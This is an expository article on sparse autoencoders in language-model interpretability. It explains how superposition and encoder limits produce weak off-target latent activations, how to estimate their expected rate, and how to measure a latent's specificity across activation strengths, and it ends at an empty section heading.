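# Weak off-target activations in sparse autoencoders and the interference behind them

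## Features, superposition and what a sparse autoencoder reports

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a language model. It breaks that activity, a long list of numbers that look meaningless, into units that each respond mostly to one recognisable thing, such as a language, a kind of code or a topic. SAEs are used in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain neural networks by taking them apart into components a person can understand. Many units fire strongly on text that fits their description and faintly on unrelated text.

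In a well-known example from *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained SAEs on a very small language model and found a unit, labelled A/1/3450, that responds to Arabic script, whether the language is Arabic, Farsi or Urdu. When the unit fires strongly, the text is nearly always in Arabic script, but when it fires weakly, the text is often something else. The weak activations may reflect a second, weaker meaning that the label misses, or they may carry no meaning and be a side effect of how the model packs information into limited space. Someone who uses the unit to detect Arabic script needs to know which, and the answer depends on how a model stores information and how an SAE reads it.

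### Features as directions

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, short chunks such as a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Outside the Latin alphabet, a token can be smaller than a character. For example, the model that Bricken and colleagues studied receives the Arabic letter ث as two tokens, and the Arabic-script unit typically fires only on the second. For every token, each layer of the model computes a list of $m$ numbers, the activation vector $x$. In the layer that Bricken and colleagues studied, $m$ is 512, one number per neuron.

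Most neurons don't stand for just one thing. For example, one neuron in that model responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers therefore look for meaning in directions, which are particular combinations of neurons. A *feature* is a property of the input that the model represents as a direction in its activation space. "Is in Arabic script" is a plausible example.

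"Feature" is hard to define more precisely. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions without committing to one. The first, any function of the input, includes arbitrary mixtures such as cat-plus-car. The second, any property humans understand, would exclude, for example, a chemical structure that a protein-folding model has learned but chemists have not yet discovered. They leaned towards the third, properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, but conceded that it is slightly circular.

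If features are directions, an activation vector is a sum of them. Write $v_j$ for the direction of feature $j$, scaled to length one, and $f_j$ for how strongly that feature is present on the token (zero if it is absent). Then

$$x \approx f_1 v_1 + f_2 v_2 + f_3 v_3 + \dots$$

This is the linear representation hypothesis, and it does not fit every feature. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) discusses the days of the week, which lie around a circle in a two-dimensional plane, so a single direction describes them badly.

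The simplest way to read a feature off is the dot product: multiply two vectors entry by entry and add up the results. For vectors of length one the dot product is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Taking the dot product of $x$ with $v_i$ gives

$$v_i \cdot x \approx f_i + \sum_{j \neq i} (v_i \cdot v_j)\, f_j .$$

The term $f_i$ is the value we want. The sum is *interference*, the amount the other active features add to or subtract from the reading because their directions overlap with $v_i$. If all the directions were at right angles to each other, the sum would be zero and every reading would be exact.

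### Why the directions overlap

A space of $m$ dimensions can have at most $m$ directions that are all at right angles to each other. On a flat map, north and east are two such directions, and any third direction points partly along or against at least one of them. Likewise, once 512 directions in a 512-dimensional space are all at right angles, any further direction is a mixture of them and so has a non-zero dot product with at least one.

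A model that would benefit from more than $m$ features can either drop the surplus or let directions overlap. The second option, storing more features than there are dimensions, is called *superposition*. Allowing a small amount of overlap makes room for many more features because, as Elhage and colleagues point out, the number of directions *almost* at right angles to each other can grow exponentially with the dimension. The overlap also causes little interference if features are rare. In the formula above, feature $j$ disturbs the reading of feature $i$ only on tokens where feature $j$ is present, and most features are absent from most text.

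Shi and colleagues work through the smallest possible case, two features in one dimension. Each feature is independently present (1) with probability $p$ and otherwise absent (0). One points in the positive direction and the other in the negative, so $x = f_1 - f_2$. The first is read as $\text{ReLU}(x)$ and the second as $\text{ReLU}(-x)$, where ReLU keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. These readings are wrong only when both features are present and cancel out, which happens with probability $p^2$ and gives a total expected squared error of $2p^2$. Giving the whole dimension to one feature and always reading the other as absent gives an expected squared error of $p$. Sharing the dimension therefore gives a smaller error whenever $p$ is below one half, and the error is fifty times smaller for features present on one token in a hundred.

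Shi and colleagues show that without the ReLU, no linear reading recovers more than half the variance of either feature, however rare the two are. The ReLU removes negative interference but leaves positive interference, so "one feature activating looks like other features slightly activating", as Elhage and colleagues put it. They found that a toy network with two dimensions and five sparse features arranges the five feature directions as a regular pentagon. Each direction is 72 degrees from its two neighbours (dot product about 0.31) and 144 degrees from the other two (about −0.81). If only one feature is present, at strength 1, the ReLU sets the two negative readings to zero, but the two neighbouring features still read about 0.31 each, although neither is in the input.

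Subtracting 0.31 from every reading before the ReLU would set those two readings to zero. It would also shrink the genuine reading to 0.69, and it would still leave a false reading of 0.31 when both neighbours of an absent feature are present, because their contributions add up to 0.62. Setting a threshold for a real SAE involves the same trade-off.

Neurons that respond to several features motivated the search for directions, but they can occur without superposition. If two feature directions are at right angles to each other and at 45 degrees to the neuron axes, each neuron responds to both features, yet a dot product with each feature's direction still separates them without interference. The definition that Shi and colleagues adopt therefore ignores neurons. It requires that the feature directions overlap and that a single method can still recover every feature's value to a stated accuracy.

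### What the autoencoder computes

In a real model nobody knows the directions $v_j$ or the strengths $f_j$. An SAE estimates both from a large sample of activation vectors; Bricken and colleagues used 8 billion. It has two parts. The *encoder* turns an activation vector into a longer list of numbers, most of them zero:

$$z = \text{ReLU}\big(W(x - b_d) + b_e\big).$$

The *decoder* rebuilds the activation vector from that list:

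$$x \approx \hat{x} = b_d + \sum_i z_i d_i .$$

The encoder first subtracts a fixed vector $b_d$ from its input; the decoder adds the same vector back at the end. The encoder then takes the dot product of the result with each row $w_i$ of the matrix $W$, which gives one score per row, and adds a constant from $b_e$ to each score. Finally, the ReLU sets every negative score to zero, so a negative constant in $b_e$ sets a threshold that the dot product must exceed to produce a nonzero output.

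Each position in the list $z$ is one *latent*, and $z_i$ is its *activation strength* on that token. Many papers, including *Towards Monosemanticity*, also call latents "features". Shi and colleagues use separate terms because an SAE user has yet to establish whether a latent matches a feature of the model. Each latent has a decoder direction $d_i$ of length one, and together these directions form the *dictionary*. Since $d_i$ has length one, the activation strength is also the length of the latent's contribution to the rebuilt vector.

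Training adjusts $W$, $b_e$, $b_d$ and the dictionary together so as to make the following quantity small on average:

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i .$$

The squared error rewards accurate reconstruction. The other term, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the activation strengths multiplied by a coefficient $\lambda$ that the researcher picks. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) explains that a latent's magnitude must therefore improve the reconstruction enough to offset the penalty it adds. The penalty also pushes activation strengths below the values that would reconstruct $x$ best. Later designs such as JumpReLU and TopK change the rule for when a latent is active.

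This objective has no term for meaning, so training includes no check that the Arabic-script latent fires on Arabic script. A weak activation on an English token slightly increases the sparsity penalty and may add reconstruction error. If it instead reduces the reconstruction error by more than it increases the penalty, it lowers the total loss.

The dictionary size of an SAE is its number of latents, and its *L0* is the average number of latents active on a token. An SAE with 4,096 latents and an L0 of 40, for example, would use about one latent in a hundred on a typical token. Researchers choose the dictionary size, so it is not a count of the model's features. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 latents on the same 512 neurons. L0 can also mislead, because it counts a latent that is barely above zero the same as one firing at full strength.

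Two further numbers describe how well a single latent fits its label. *Specificity* is the share of the latent's firings on which the property is present. (Statisticians call this precision and use "specificity" for something else.) *Sensitivity* is the share of the property's occurrences on which the latent fires. Suppose a latent fires on 1,000 tokens, 900 of them Arabic, in a sample that contains 1,500 Arabic tokens. Its specificity is 90% and its sensitivity is 60%. The 100 firings on other text are *off-target activations*, which lower specificity but don't affect sensitivity. Counting them requires a *proxy*, an independent computable test for the property. A proxy for Arabic script is easy to write because the characters occupy known Unicode blocks, but one for a property like "text about fantasy games" is much harder.

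### Overlap in the model, errors in the reading

People call off-target activations "noise" without saying where the noise arises. Some of it comes from the overlap between directions in the model's own activity, which exists whether or not anyone trains an SAE. Some comes from mistakes that the SAE makes in reading that activity. To see how they combine, put the sum of features into the encoder. Leaving aside whatever part of $x$ the features do not account for, the score of latent $i$ before the ReLU is

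$$(w_i \cdot v_i)\, f_i + \sum_{j \neq i} (w_i \cdot v_j)\, f_j + (b_e)_i .$$

The overlaps $v_i \cdot v_j$ are properties of the model, but feature $j$ leaks into latent $i$ through $w_i \cdot v_j$, which also depends on the encoder. Training can turn the encoder row $w_i$ away from features that would often interfere. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, stress that this leakage need not be mutual. The overlap between two dictionary directions is the same in either order, but a Hebrew feature can leak into an Arabic latent's score while the Arabic feature barely affects the Hebrew latent's score.

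The encoder row cannot be orthogonal to every other feature if those features together span the whole space, as one expects when there are far more features than dimensions. A perfect dictionary would not solve this by itself. Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026) note in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* that projecting $x$ onto exactly the right direction still mixes in the other features that overlap with it.

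A more sophisticated method could identify features more accurately from the same activity. If the Arabic and Hebrew directions have a dot product of 0.2 and a Hebrew token activates its feature at strength 10, the plain Arabic reading is 2. A method that had already found the Hebrew feature could attribute those 2 units to it and set the Arabic reading back to zero, which statisticians call explaining away. The standard encoder can't do this, because it computes every score in one pass and no latent's score depends on which other latents are active. Vafaii and colleagues prove a version of this limit for features that are either on or off, with random noise added. If a feature's dictionary direction is neither perpendicular nor parallel to some other one, no function of a single weighted sum of $x$ gives, for every $x$, the correct probability that the feature is present.

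The alternative is to search for the best sparse combination of dictionary directions separately for each input. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) describes an SAE as a fast approximation to that search. Training spreads the computation needed for the search over all inputs, which loses some accuracy on each. This loss is called the amortisation gap. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) proves that an encoder made of one linear map and one simple nonlinearity must have a gap above zero, in the setting where a full search can recover the right answer.

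The dictionary can also be wrong. Bricken and colleagues suggest that a latent whose direction is at a slight angle to the ideal one could behave inconsistently, particularly at low activation strengths. A more thorough search using the same directions will not fix this. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) separates encoder errors from dictionary errors by freezing the dictionary and replacing the encoder with a search for each input. Errors that disappear came from the encoder, while those that remain point to the dictionary, although some may come from overlaps too severe for any inference method to undo.

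A more powerful encoder is not obviously better. Bricken and colleagues chose a simple one partly because the model's own layers also read their input with weighted sums and simple nonlinearities, so a more elaborate search might recover features that the model itself cannot access. If they are right, a weak activation of an Arabic feature on a Hebrew token is wrong about the text but may accurately reflect what the next layer receives. The argument is plausible, but Shi and colleagues note that Rajamanoharan and colleagues, who took it up in 2024, did not test it.

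### What an interpreter has to decide

When a latent fires weakly on inputs that do not fit its label, the interpreter should first estimate how much off-target activation would come from overlap alone. Without that estimate, they cannot tell whether the observed amount is large. They should then measure what the latent responds to at each activation strength, from barely active to its maximum. If the weak activations exceed the estimate or show a pattern, the interpreter has to find the cause, which may be the model, the encoder, the dictionary or a label that is too narrow.

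Even when we know what causes the weak activations, we need a separate test to find out whether they carry usable information. It makes sense to choose a *cutoff*, the score a latent must exceed to count as active, only after that test, because every cutoff discards some true firings along with the false ones. Interference also complicates tracing how features influence each other, because it produces connections between unrelated features in the model's weights. Deciding when weak activations can safely be ignored as noise is still a matter of judgement.

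## Estimating how much off-target activation superposition should produce

To estimate how often overlap alone makes a latent fire on unrelated text, start from its score before the ReLU and add a term for $r$, whatever part of the encoder's input $x - b_d$ the features do not account for. With $b_i$ for the latent's own entry in $b_e$, the score is

$$s_i = (w_i \cdot v_i)\, f_i + \sum_{j \neq i} (w_i \cdot v_j)\, f_j + w_i \cdot r + b_i .$$

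Shi and colleagues call the first three terms the signal, the cross-talk (another word for interference) and the residual. On a token that lacks feature $i$, the signal is zero, so the latent fires only if the interference and residual sum to more than $-b_i$. How often this happens depends on how many other features are active, how strong they are, and how much $w_i$ overlaps with their directions. Nobody knows these numbers for a real model, but plausible values give a usable estimate.

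The formula predicts firing directly for any SAE that computes each latent from a single weighted sum of the input. Vafaii and colleagues point out that this covers ReLU and JumpReLU designs but not TopK. A TopK SAE keeps a fixed number of the highest scores on each token, so whether a latent fires also depends on all the other latents' scores.

### Five features in a plane

In the pentagon that Elhage and colleagues found, a bias of −0.309 removes the false readings next to a single active feature but cuts the true reading from 1 to 0.691. Longer direction vectors can make up for that loss. If the network lengthens all five so that every dot product grows by a factor of 1.447, and sets the bias to −0.447, the true reading returns to 1 and both neighbours read zero. This correction is exact only for a feature at full strength. A feature at strength 0.5 reads 0.28, and one below 0.309 reads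 zero. Active strengths in the toy data are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so this network would miss 31% of occurrences. The trained networks use a milder correction, with a slightly negative bias and slightly longer directions.

With the features numbered 1 to 5 around the pentagon, no bias helps if features 1 and 3 are both present at strength 1. Feature 2, which lies between them, then reads 0.618, while features 1 and 3 each lose 0.809 to the other and read only 0.191. The false reading is about three times as large as the true ones. The two vectors add up to exactly the activation that feature 2 would produce alone at strength 0.618, so no method could distinguish the two cases using only the activation vector. A method could only choose between them by assuming that one active feature is more likely than two.

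That guess is usually right when features are rare. If each of the five features is present in 5% of inputs, independently of the others, then 20.4% of inputs contain exactly one feature and 2.3% contain two or more. Among inputs that contain at least one feature, only one in ten can cause this kind of confusion.

The pentagon also shows that a separate encoder row can avoid interference from particular features, but that this increases interference from others. Suppose the encoder row for feature 1 has length one and is turned 18 degrees away from feature 2. Its overlap with feature 2 falls from 0.309 to zero, while its overlap with feature 1 drops only from 1 to 0.951. However, its overlap with feature 5, on the other side, rises from 0.309 to 0.588. This change helps if feature 2 is common and feature 5 is rare, but hurts if they are equally common.

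Three features in a plane are a much easier case. Shi and colleagues note that directions 120 degrees apart overlap by −½, so a single active feature produces only negative interference. The ReLU removes this interference exactly, however strong the feature is, and the network needs no bias. Weak false activations therefore require positive overlaps, which become unavoidable once enough features share the space.

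### Many features in random directions

Thousands of features have too many overlaps to list, but we can treat each overlap as the dot product of a fixed unit vector and a random unit vector in $m$ dimensions. If we rotate the space so that the fixed vector lies along the first axis, the dot product is the first entry of the random vector. The squares of that vector's $m$ entries add up to 1 and are equal on average, so the average squared dot product is $1/m$. The mean dot product is zero because positive and negative values are equally likely. In 768 dimensions, the typical size of an overlap is therefore $1/\sqrt{768}$, or about 0.036.

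Now let $k$ features be active at strength 1. An absent feature's reading is the sum of $k$ such overlaps, each with variance $1/m$. Variances of independent terms add, so the sum has variance $k/m$ and a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{k/m}.$$

For $m = 768$ and $k = 50$, the standard deviation is 0.255, about a quarter of the reading from a feature that is present. A cutoff of 0.5 is therefore 1.96 standard deviations above zero. The sum of many small independent terms roughly follows a normal distribution, so about 2.5% of absent features exceed the cutoff. In a model with 16,384 features, that is about 410 false readings per token.

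The expected number of false readings is very sensitive to both the cutoff and the number of active features. The table gives this number for 16,384 absent features in 768 dimensions.

| Active features | Standard deviation | Above 0.25 | Above 0.5 | Above 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.18 | 1,360 | 46 | 0.3 |
| 50 | 0.26 | 2,680 | 410 | 27 |
| 100 | 0.36 | 4,000 | 1,360 | 310 |

Width matters just as much. With 2,304 dimensions, the width of the open language model Gemma-2-2B, the 410 false readings shrink to about 6.

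Even a small error rate can make a latent unspecific, because absent features vastly outnumber present ones. In the example with 50 active features and a cutoff of 0.5, about 49 of the 50 are correctly read as active, but there are also 410 false readings, so only 11% of firings are genuine. A latent's cutoff can therefore be well above its typical interference while most of its firings are still off target.

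A trained SAE with an L0 of 50 has only 50 activations per token in total, so it cannot produce the 410 false ones in the example. Reducing the false activations to 10 per token would require a threshold of about 0.83, and a quarter of the genuine readings would fall below it. The sparsity penalty pushes thresholds upward, so the estimate should use a latent's actual threshold rather than a round number like 0.5.

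Nor does one need to know $k$. When the directions are random, the squared length of the activation vector is roughly the sum of the squared strengths of the active features. The standard deviation of the interference is therefore about $\lVert x \rVert / \sqrt{m}$, and anyone who can run the model can measure that. For an SAE latent, subtract $b_d$ and multiply by the length of the encoder row:

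$$\text{standard deviation of the score} \approx \frac{\lVert w_i \rVert \, \lVert x - b_d \rVert}{\sqrt{m}} .$$

Dividing $-b_i$ by this number gives the latent's threshold in standard deviations, which can be converted to a firing rate with a table of the normal distribution. The predicted off-target firing rate is 2.3% of tokens for a threshold of two standard deviations and 0.13% for a threshold of three. If a latent with a threshold of three standard deviations fires faintly on 5% of unrelated tokens, random overlap is not a good explanation.

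### How sparsity determines the amount of overlap

The estimate takes for granted that a model stores many overlapping features. The toy networks show when training leads to that. Elhage and colleagues generated lists of feature strengths in which each entry is zero with a set probability, the sparsity, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. A network compresses the list $f$ into fewer numbers and then rebuilds it. If the feature directions are the columns of a matrix $V$, the output is

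$$\hat f = \text{ReLU}(V^\top V f + b).$$

Training minimises the squared error, weighted by each feature's importance. The off-diagonal entries of $V^\top V$ are the overlaps, so the matrix shows the interference directly.

In one experiment, the network had to store 20 features of declining importance in five dimensions. When features were always present, it gave each of the five most important ones its own dimension and ignored the rest, using a positive bias to output each ignored feature's average value. As features became sparser, it began to store less important ones in opposite pairs, with two features sharing one dimension. At high sparsity, all the features overlapped, positive interference appeared, and the biases turned negative to filter it. A version without the ReLU did not use superposition at any sparsity.

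With five features in two dimensions, the network went through the same stages, storing two features when all were always present, four at 80% sparsity, and all five, as the pentagon, at 90%. The changes are abrupt. When the researchers made one of five equally important features about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the pentagon collapsed into two opposite pairs and the network dropped the rare feature.

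The ratio $k/m$ helps explain where the changes happen. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, trained similar networks with 100 features and 20 dimensions. The networks dropped most features at a sparsity of 0.7 or below and represented all of them at 0.98 or above. At 0.7, about 30 features are active at once, with an average strength of 0.85. Storing all 100 in random directions would then produce interference with a standard deviation of about 1.0, which is larger than the signal. At 0.98, only two features are active on average, and the standard deviation falls to about 0.3, which a ReLU with a suitable bias can mostly remove. This estimate is rough because trained directions are not random, but it puts the boundary in the right region.

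For large networks, *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) derives a stronger result. It assumes that features are independent and equally common, and that many are active at once but only a small fraction of the total. Under these conditions, storing a few more features than there are dimensions always helps more than it hurts, so an arrangement without overlap is never the best one. If real language models are even roughly like this, we should not expect any latent to have zero interference.

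How much a network can gain from superposition depends on how well it filters out small errors. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026), in *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, proved bounds for a network that raises each reading to an odd power $q$ instead of applying a ReLU. Cubing leaves a reading of 1 unchanged but turns 0.3 into 0.027, so it suppresses small errors much more than large signals. They measure gain as the reduction in squared error compared with always outputting zero. If each feature is present with probability $p$ and the network has $m$ dimensions, the gain without superposition is of order $pm$. With superposition it can reach order $pm^q$ once $p$ falls below about $m^{-q}$. For $q = 3$ and $m = 10$, that is up to a hundred times more, ignoring constants.

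This is because the cube of a dot product in $m$ dimensions is itself a dot product in $m^3$ dimensions, so for very sparse inputs the network behaves as if it had $m^3$ dimensions. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner also optimised such networks numerically, with 6,000 features in 10 and 15 dimensions, and the results followed the predicted line when features were very rare. For more common features, their upper and lower bounds differ, and the true gain is unknown. The model also has no bias, and its strengths are negative as often as positive, so these figures don't apply to an SAE with a ReLU. But the result suggests that a model with good filters can store features much more densely than a plain dot product could read them. An SAE whose filter is worse than the model's own would then show interference that the model's later layers largely suppress.

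### Overlap at realistic sizes

Toy networks with a handful of dimensions have very large overlaps between feature directions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) came closer to a language model in *SynthSAEBench* by building a synthetic data set with 16,384 known feature directions in 768 dimensions. They drew the directions at random and then adjusted them slightly to reduce overlap. A feature's largest overlap with any other feature averages about 0.15, four times the typical overlap of 0.036, because it is the largest of more than 16,000 overlaps.

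Both figures shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{m}$ as the model gets wider, and they barely depend on the number of features. Even with ten trillion features, the average largest overlap drops below 0.1 once the model has 6,000 dimensions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give $\sqrt{\ln N / m}$ as a simple approximation for $N$ features, but it is too low, giving 0.11 for their own benchmark. The variant $\sqrt{2 \ln N / m}$ gives 0.16, much closer to the measured value. They estimate that their benchmark has about as much overlap as a billion features would have in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B.

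The benchmark also provides a check on the formula for the standard deviation. Its activation vectors have an average length of 28, chosen to match a layer of the small language model Pythia-160m. Dividing by $\sqrt{768}$ gives interference with a standard deviation of 1.01. On average 34 features are active, with strengths between about 4 and 5, which gives a second estimate of $4.5 \times \sqrt{34/768}$, or 0.95. The two estimates agree to within about 6%, and both put typical interference at a little over a fifth of a genuine activation.

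Could a model arrange its features better than at random? On average, hardly. The Welch bound, a result from signal processing, sets a minimum for the average squared overlap among $N$ directions in $m$ dimensions:

$$\frac{N - m}{m(N - 1)} .$$

For the benchmark's 16,384 directions, this is 0.00124, only 5% below the random value of $1/768$, or 0.00130. If all features are equally common and equally strong, no arrangement of the directions can reduce the typical error much.

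Directions can be arranged so that their largest overlaps are smaller than those of random directions. A construction by Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner uses only 512 of the 768 dimensions to produce 262,144 directions, no two of which overlap by more than 0.088, well below 0.15. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore go too far when they argue from packing bounds that even the best arrangement would have nearly the same largest overlaps as a random one. But Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner doubt that ordinary training finds anything so regular, so random directions remain a reasonable default for estimating the largest overlaps. For the average overlap, random directions are close to the best possible.

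If the variance of the interference is $k/m$, doubling the width $m$ should halve the squared error it causes. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) provides some evidence for this scaling in trained networks. It reports that in toy models with heavy superposition, the loss falls as a power of the width, with an exponent close to 1.

### Where the assumptions fail

The calculation with 50 active features relied on the assumptions that the features are independent, have equal strengths and point in random directions. None of these assumptions holds in a language model. Some make the estimate too high, and others make it too low.

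Unequal strengths are the easiest to correct for. The variance depends on the sum of squared strengths, so a feature at strength 5 contributes as much as 25 features at strength 1. If 5 of the 50 active features have strength 5 and the other 45 have strength 1, the standard deviation rises from 0.255 to 0.47, and the number of false readings above 0.5 rises from 410 to about 2,360. Measuring the length of the activation vector accounts for this increase. Weak features are still harder to detect, though, because they have to stand out against the overlaps of the strong ones. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made firing strengths more variable, the latents of every SAE they tested became worse at detecting features, because low-strength firings were hard to tell from interference.

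Features also differ enormously in how common they are. For one latent followed across many tokens, and independent features, the variance of the interference is

$$\sum_{j \neq i} (w_i \cdot v_j)^2 \, \text{Var}(f_j).$$

A feature that is either 0 or 1 and present with probability $p$ has variance $p(1-p)$. The probabilities in SynthSAEBench run from 0.4 down to 0.0005, so at equal overlap the most common feature contributes about 480 times as much variance as the rarest. Two latents with the same threshold can therefore have very different amounts of off-target activation, depending on whether their directions lie near a common feature, and an average over the whole dictionary does not show this difference.

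The assumption that features are independent is harder to correct. In the benchmark, as in language, features form hierarchies, so "golden retriever" can only be active when "dog" is. When features occur together, the number of active features varies more from token to token, so more tokens have a lot of interference than the average suggests. Their contributions may also stop cancelling. In the example, fifty overlaps of random sign add up to about 0.26, but fifty positive overlaps of average size would add up to 1.44. An attacker can look for such combinations. Elhage and colleagues searched for the small input changes that would do the most damage to their toy networks, and found that the networks became more than three times as vulnerable as superposition increased.

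When features were correlated, the toy networks did not arrange them in random directions. They put features that occur together at right angles where there was room, and side by side where there was not. Features that never occur together ended up opposite each other. In a larger test, with two groups of ten correlated features in ten dimensions, the features within each group were nearly at right angles, so all the serious overlap was between groups. This kind of arrangement lowers interference on most inputs, so an estimate that assumes random directions would be too high. Elhage and colleagues warn that it is very unclear how much of this applies to real networks. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) adds that interference behaves like unstructured noise only if features are sparse and weakly correlated.

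The same work notes that a few directions often account for most of the variation in real data, including text. The formula based on vector length assumes that the variation is spread evenly over all $m$ dimensions, so its estimate will be too low for a latent whose encoder row lies along one of these dominant directions and too high for the others. A simple remedy is to measure how much the latent's own score varies on unrelated text, but this measurement also includes the effects of causes other than overlap, so it isn't an independent baseline.

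Finally, the encoder learns its directions and thresholds, which can greatly reduce off-target activation. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used correct labels to train a linear classifier for each of the 4,096 most common features in their benchmark. Like an SAE latent, each classifier compares one weighted sum of the activation vector with a threshold. On average, the classifiers reached a specificity of 98% and a sensitivity of 97%. Their average F1 score, which combines the two measures, was 0.974, while the best SAE reached about 0.88. The features overlapped equally for both, so the gap comes from what the SAE learned rather than from the geometry. The comparison is a little unfair to the SAEs, which had no labels and only 4,096 latents for 16,384 features. Still, it gives interpreters reason to doubt that a latent's poor specificity is an unavoidable effect of superposition.

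### What the estimate predicts for a single latent

If random overlap is the cause, most off-target activations should be just above the threshold. Of the 410 false readings above the 0.5 threshold in the example, only 27 exceed 0.75 (the other 93% are within 0.25 of the threshold), and on average fewer than one exceeds 1. Random overlap would not explain a latent that regularly fires on unrelated text at half its maximum strength or more, unless some other feature is unusually strong.

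Latents should also fire off-target more often on tokens with long activation vectors. Doubling the length doubles the standard deviation, which in the example raises the share of absent features with values above 0.5 from 2.5% to about 16%. This prediction is easy to check because you don't have to label the latent.

The affected latents are those whose encoder rows tilt slightly towards the activation vector as a whole. In the example, a reading of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of about 86 degrees, and 90 degrees would give zero. With 50 equally strong features, a single feature rarely causes this tilt. The closest of the 50 typically contributes only about 0.08, so a reading of 0.5 needs many small contributions that happen to add up instead of cancelling. Searching such a token for a single responsible feature will therefore probably fail.

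A single strong feature changes this. Suppose a latent overlaps by 0.15 with another feature, which is about the average largest overlap in SynthSAEBench. When that feature is present at strength 1, the latent exceeds the cutoff of 0.5 on about 8% of tokens, compared with 2.5% when it is absent. At strength 5, the feature adds 0.75 to the latent, which then exceeds the cutoff about 84% of the time. The overlaps are fixed once training ends, so the same unrelated feature will repeatedly activate the same latent. An Arabic-script latent could fire weakly on nearly every HTTP request only because the two directions overlap. A recognisable pattern in the weak activations is therefore not enough to show that the latent has a second meaning.

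## Measuring what a latent responds to at each strength

If overlap alone makes a latent fire on unrelated text, most of those firings should be just above its threshold. A single specificity figure can't show whether they are, because it averages many weak firings with fewer strong ones. Checking this requires measuring specificity at each activation strength, from barely active to the maximum.

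### Sampling the whole range

Researchers can run the model and the SAE on a large body of text and record every token on which the latent fires. They then divide the range from zero to the highest recorded strength into equal-width intervals and draw the same number of firings at random from each. They judge every sampled firing against one written description of the latent and plot the share that fits it against the strength. If a proxy exists, a program can judge every firing and sampling is unnecessary.

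Simpler ways of sampling miss part of the range. Most firings are weak, so a random sample of firings contains few strong ones. A list of top examples leaves out the weak ones. A random sample of tokens may contain no firings. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a latent that fires on about 0.01% of tokens, some in mentions of Socrates and the rest in mentions of Los Angeles. A random sample of 1,000 tokens would contain no firings about 90% of the time, and so could not show that a description mentioning only Socrates was incomplete.

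The description has to stay the same for every interval, because a judge who can rewrite it each time can find wording that covers almost any set of firings. It also helps to hide the strength of each firing from the judge and to test the description on examples that weren't used to write it.

Fifty firings per interval are enough for a rough curve. If the true specificity in an interval is 25%, the standard error is about 6 percentage points, which is small enough to distinguish 25% from 98% easily, but not 25% from 35%.

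Equal intervals are too coarse at the bottom of the range, where interference should be concentrated. If the maximum strength is 11 and there are 11 intervals, the lowest interval covers everything from 0 to 1, so it is worth splitting further. In a JumpReLU SAE, which outputs a latent's full score once that score passes a threshold, the range starts at the threshold instead of zero.

### Why the strongest examples mislead

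Researchers often interpret a latent by reading the texts that activate it most, which can make a latent that responds to several topics seem to respond to only one. Suppose a latent fires 10,000 times on each of two topics, with an average strength of 6 on one and 5 on the other, and a standard deviation of 1 on both. If the strengths are normally distributed, the 20 strongest firings will usually include at most one example of the weaker topic, although that topic accounts for half of all firings. Bricken and colleagues saw this as a weakness of their earlier work on neurons, because many neurons that respond to unrelated things seem to have a single meaning until one examines their weaker activations.

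A label written from a latent's top examples may not describe its weaker activations. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on Anthropic's commercial language model Claude 3 Sonnet and found a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge. Its strongest activations are essentially all references to the bridge, but its weaker ones include similar bridges, other monuments and tourist attractions. The online post *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that naming the latent after the bridge gives a false sense of security, because the bridge is irrelevant most of the time the latent fires.

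The discussion thread under *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* includes an example of the harm this can do. Suppose a later latent adds up the Golden Gate latent and one for positive sentiment. The two labels explain the later latent when the Golden Gate latent is strong, but not when both inputs are weak, because nobody has worked out what a weak Golden Gate activation means. One participant suggests hiding activations below about half the maximum, which would make the label more accurate but leave the weak part of the computation unexplained.

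Automatic labelling can repeat the mistake on a large scale. In the standard method, as Zhang and Wang describe it, one language model writes a description of the latent from a small set of high-activation examples. Another model then uses the description to predict how the latent behaves on new text. Because the examples give the first model no evidence about weak activations, its description is likely to be too narrow.

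The scoring step may not catch this. Bricken and colleagues point out that Bills and colleagues had earlier scored descriptions on a mixture of the strongest examples and random text. A sparse latent is inactive on most random text, so the score mainly measures how well the description separates strong activations from no activation. A description can therefore score well even if it is wrong about every weak and medium activation.

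Bricken and colleagues gave their labelling model, Claude 2, 49 examples from across the latent's activation range. Ten came from the top interval, two from each of twelve lower intervals, and five from random text. The other ten showed the latent's top tokens in different contexts, to show whether the latent responds to the token itself or to its context. Claude then predicted the activations on 60 new examples with a similar spread.

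This sampling makes firings far more common in the test than in ordinary text. Bricken and colleagues also tried weighting the examples to restore the true frequencies. Almost all the weight then went to random text, where the latents were nearly always off, and many latents scored close to zero. With those weights, even a small rate of false predictions gives a good description a poor score, while a description that predicts almost no firings can do well. Scoring each interval separately avoids this problem because it doesn't combine weak firings, strong firings and inactivity into one number.

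### Arabic and Hebrew script

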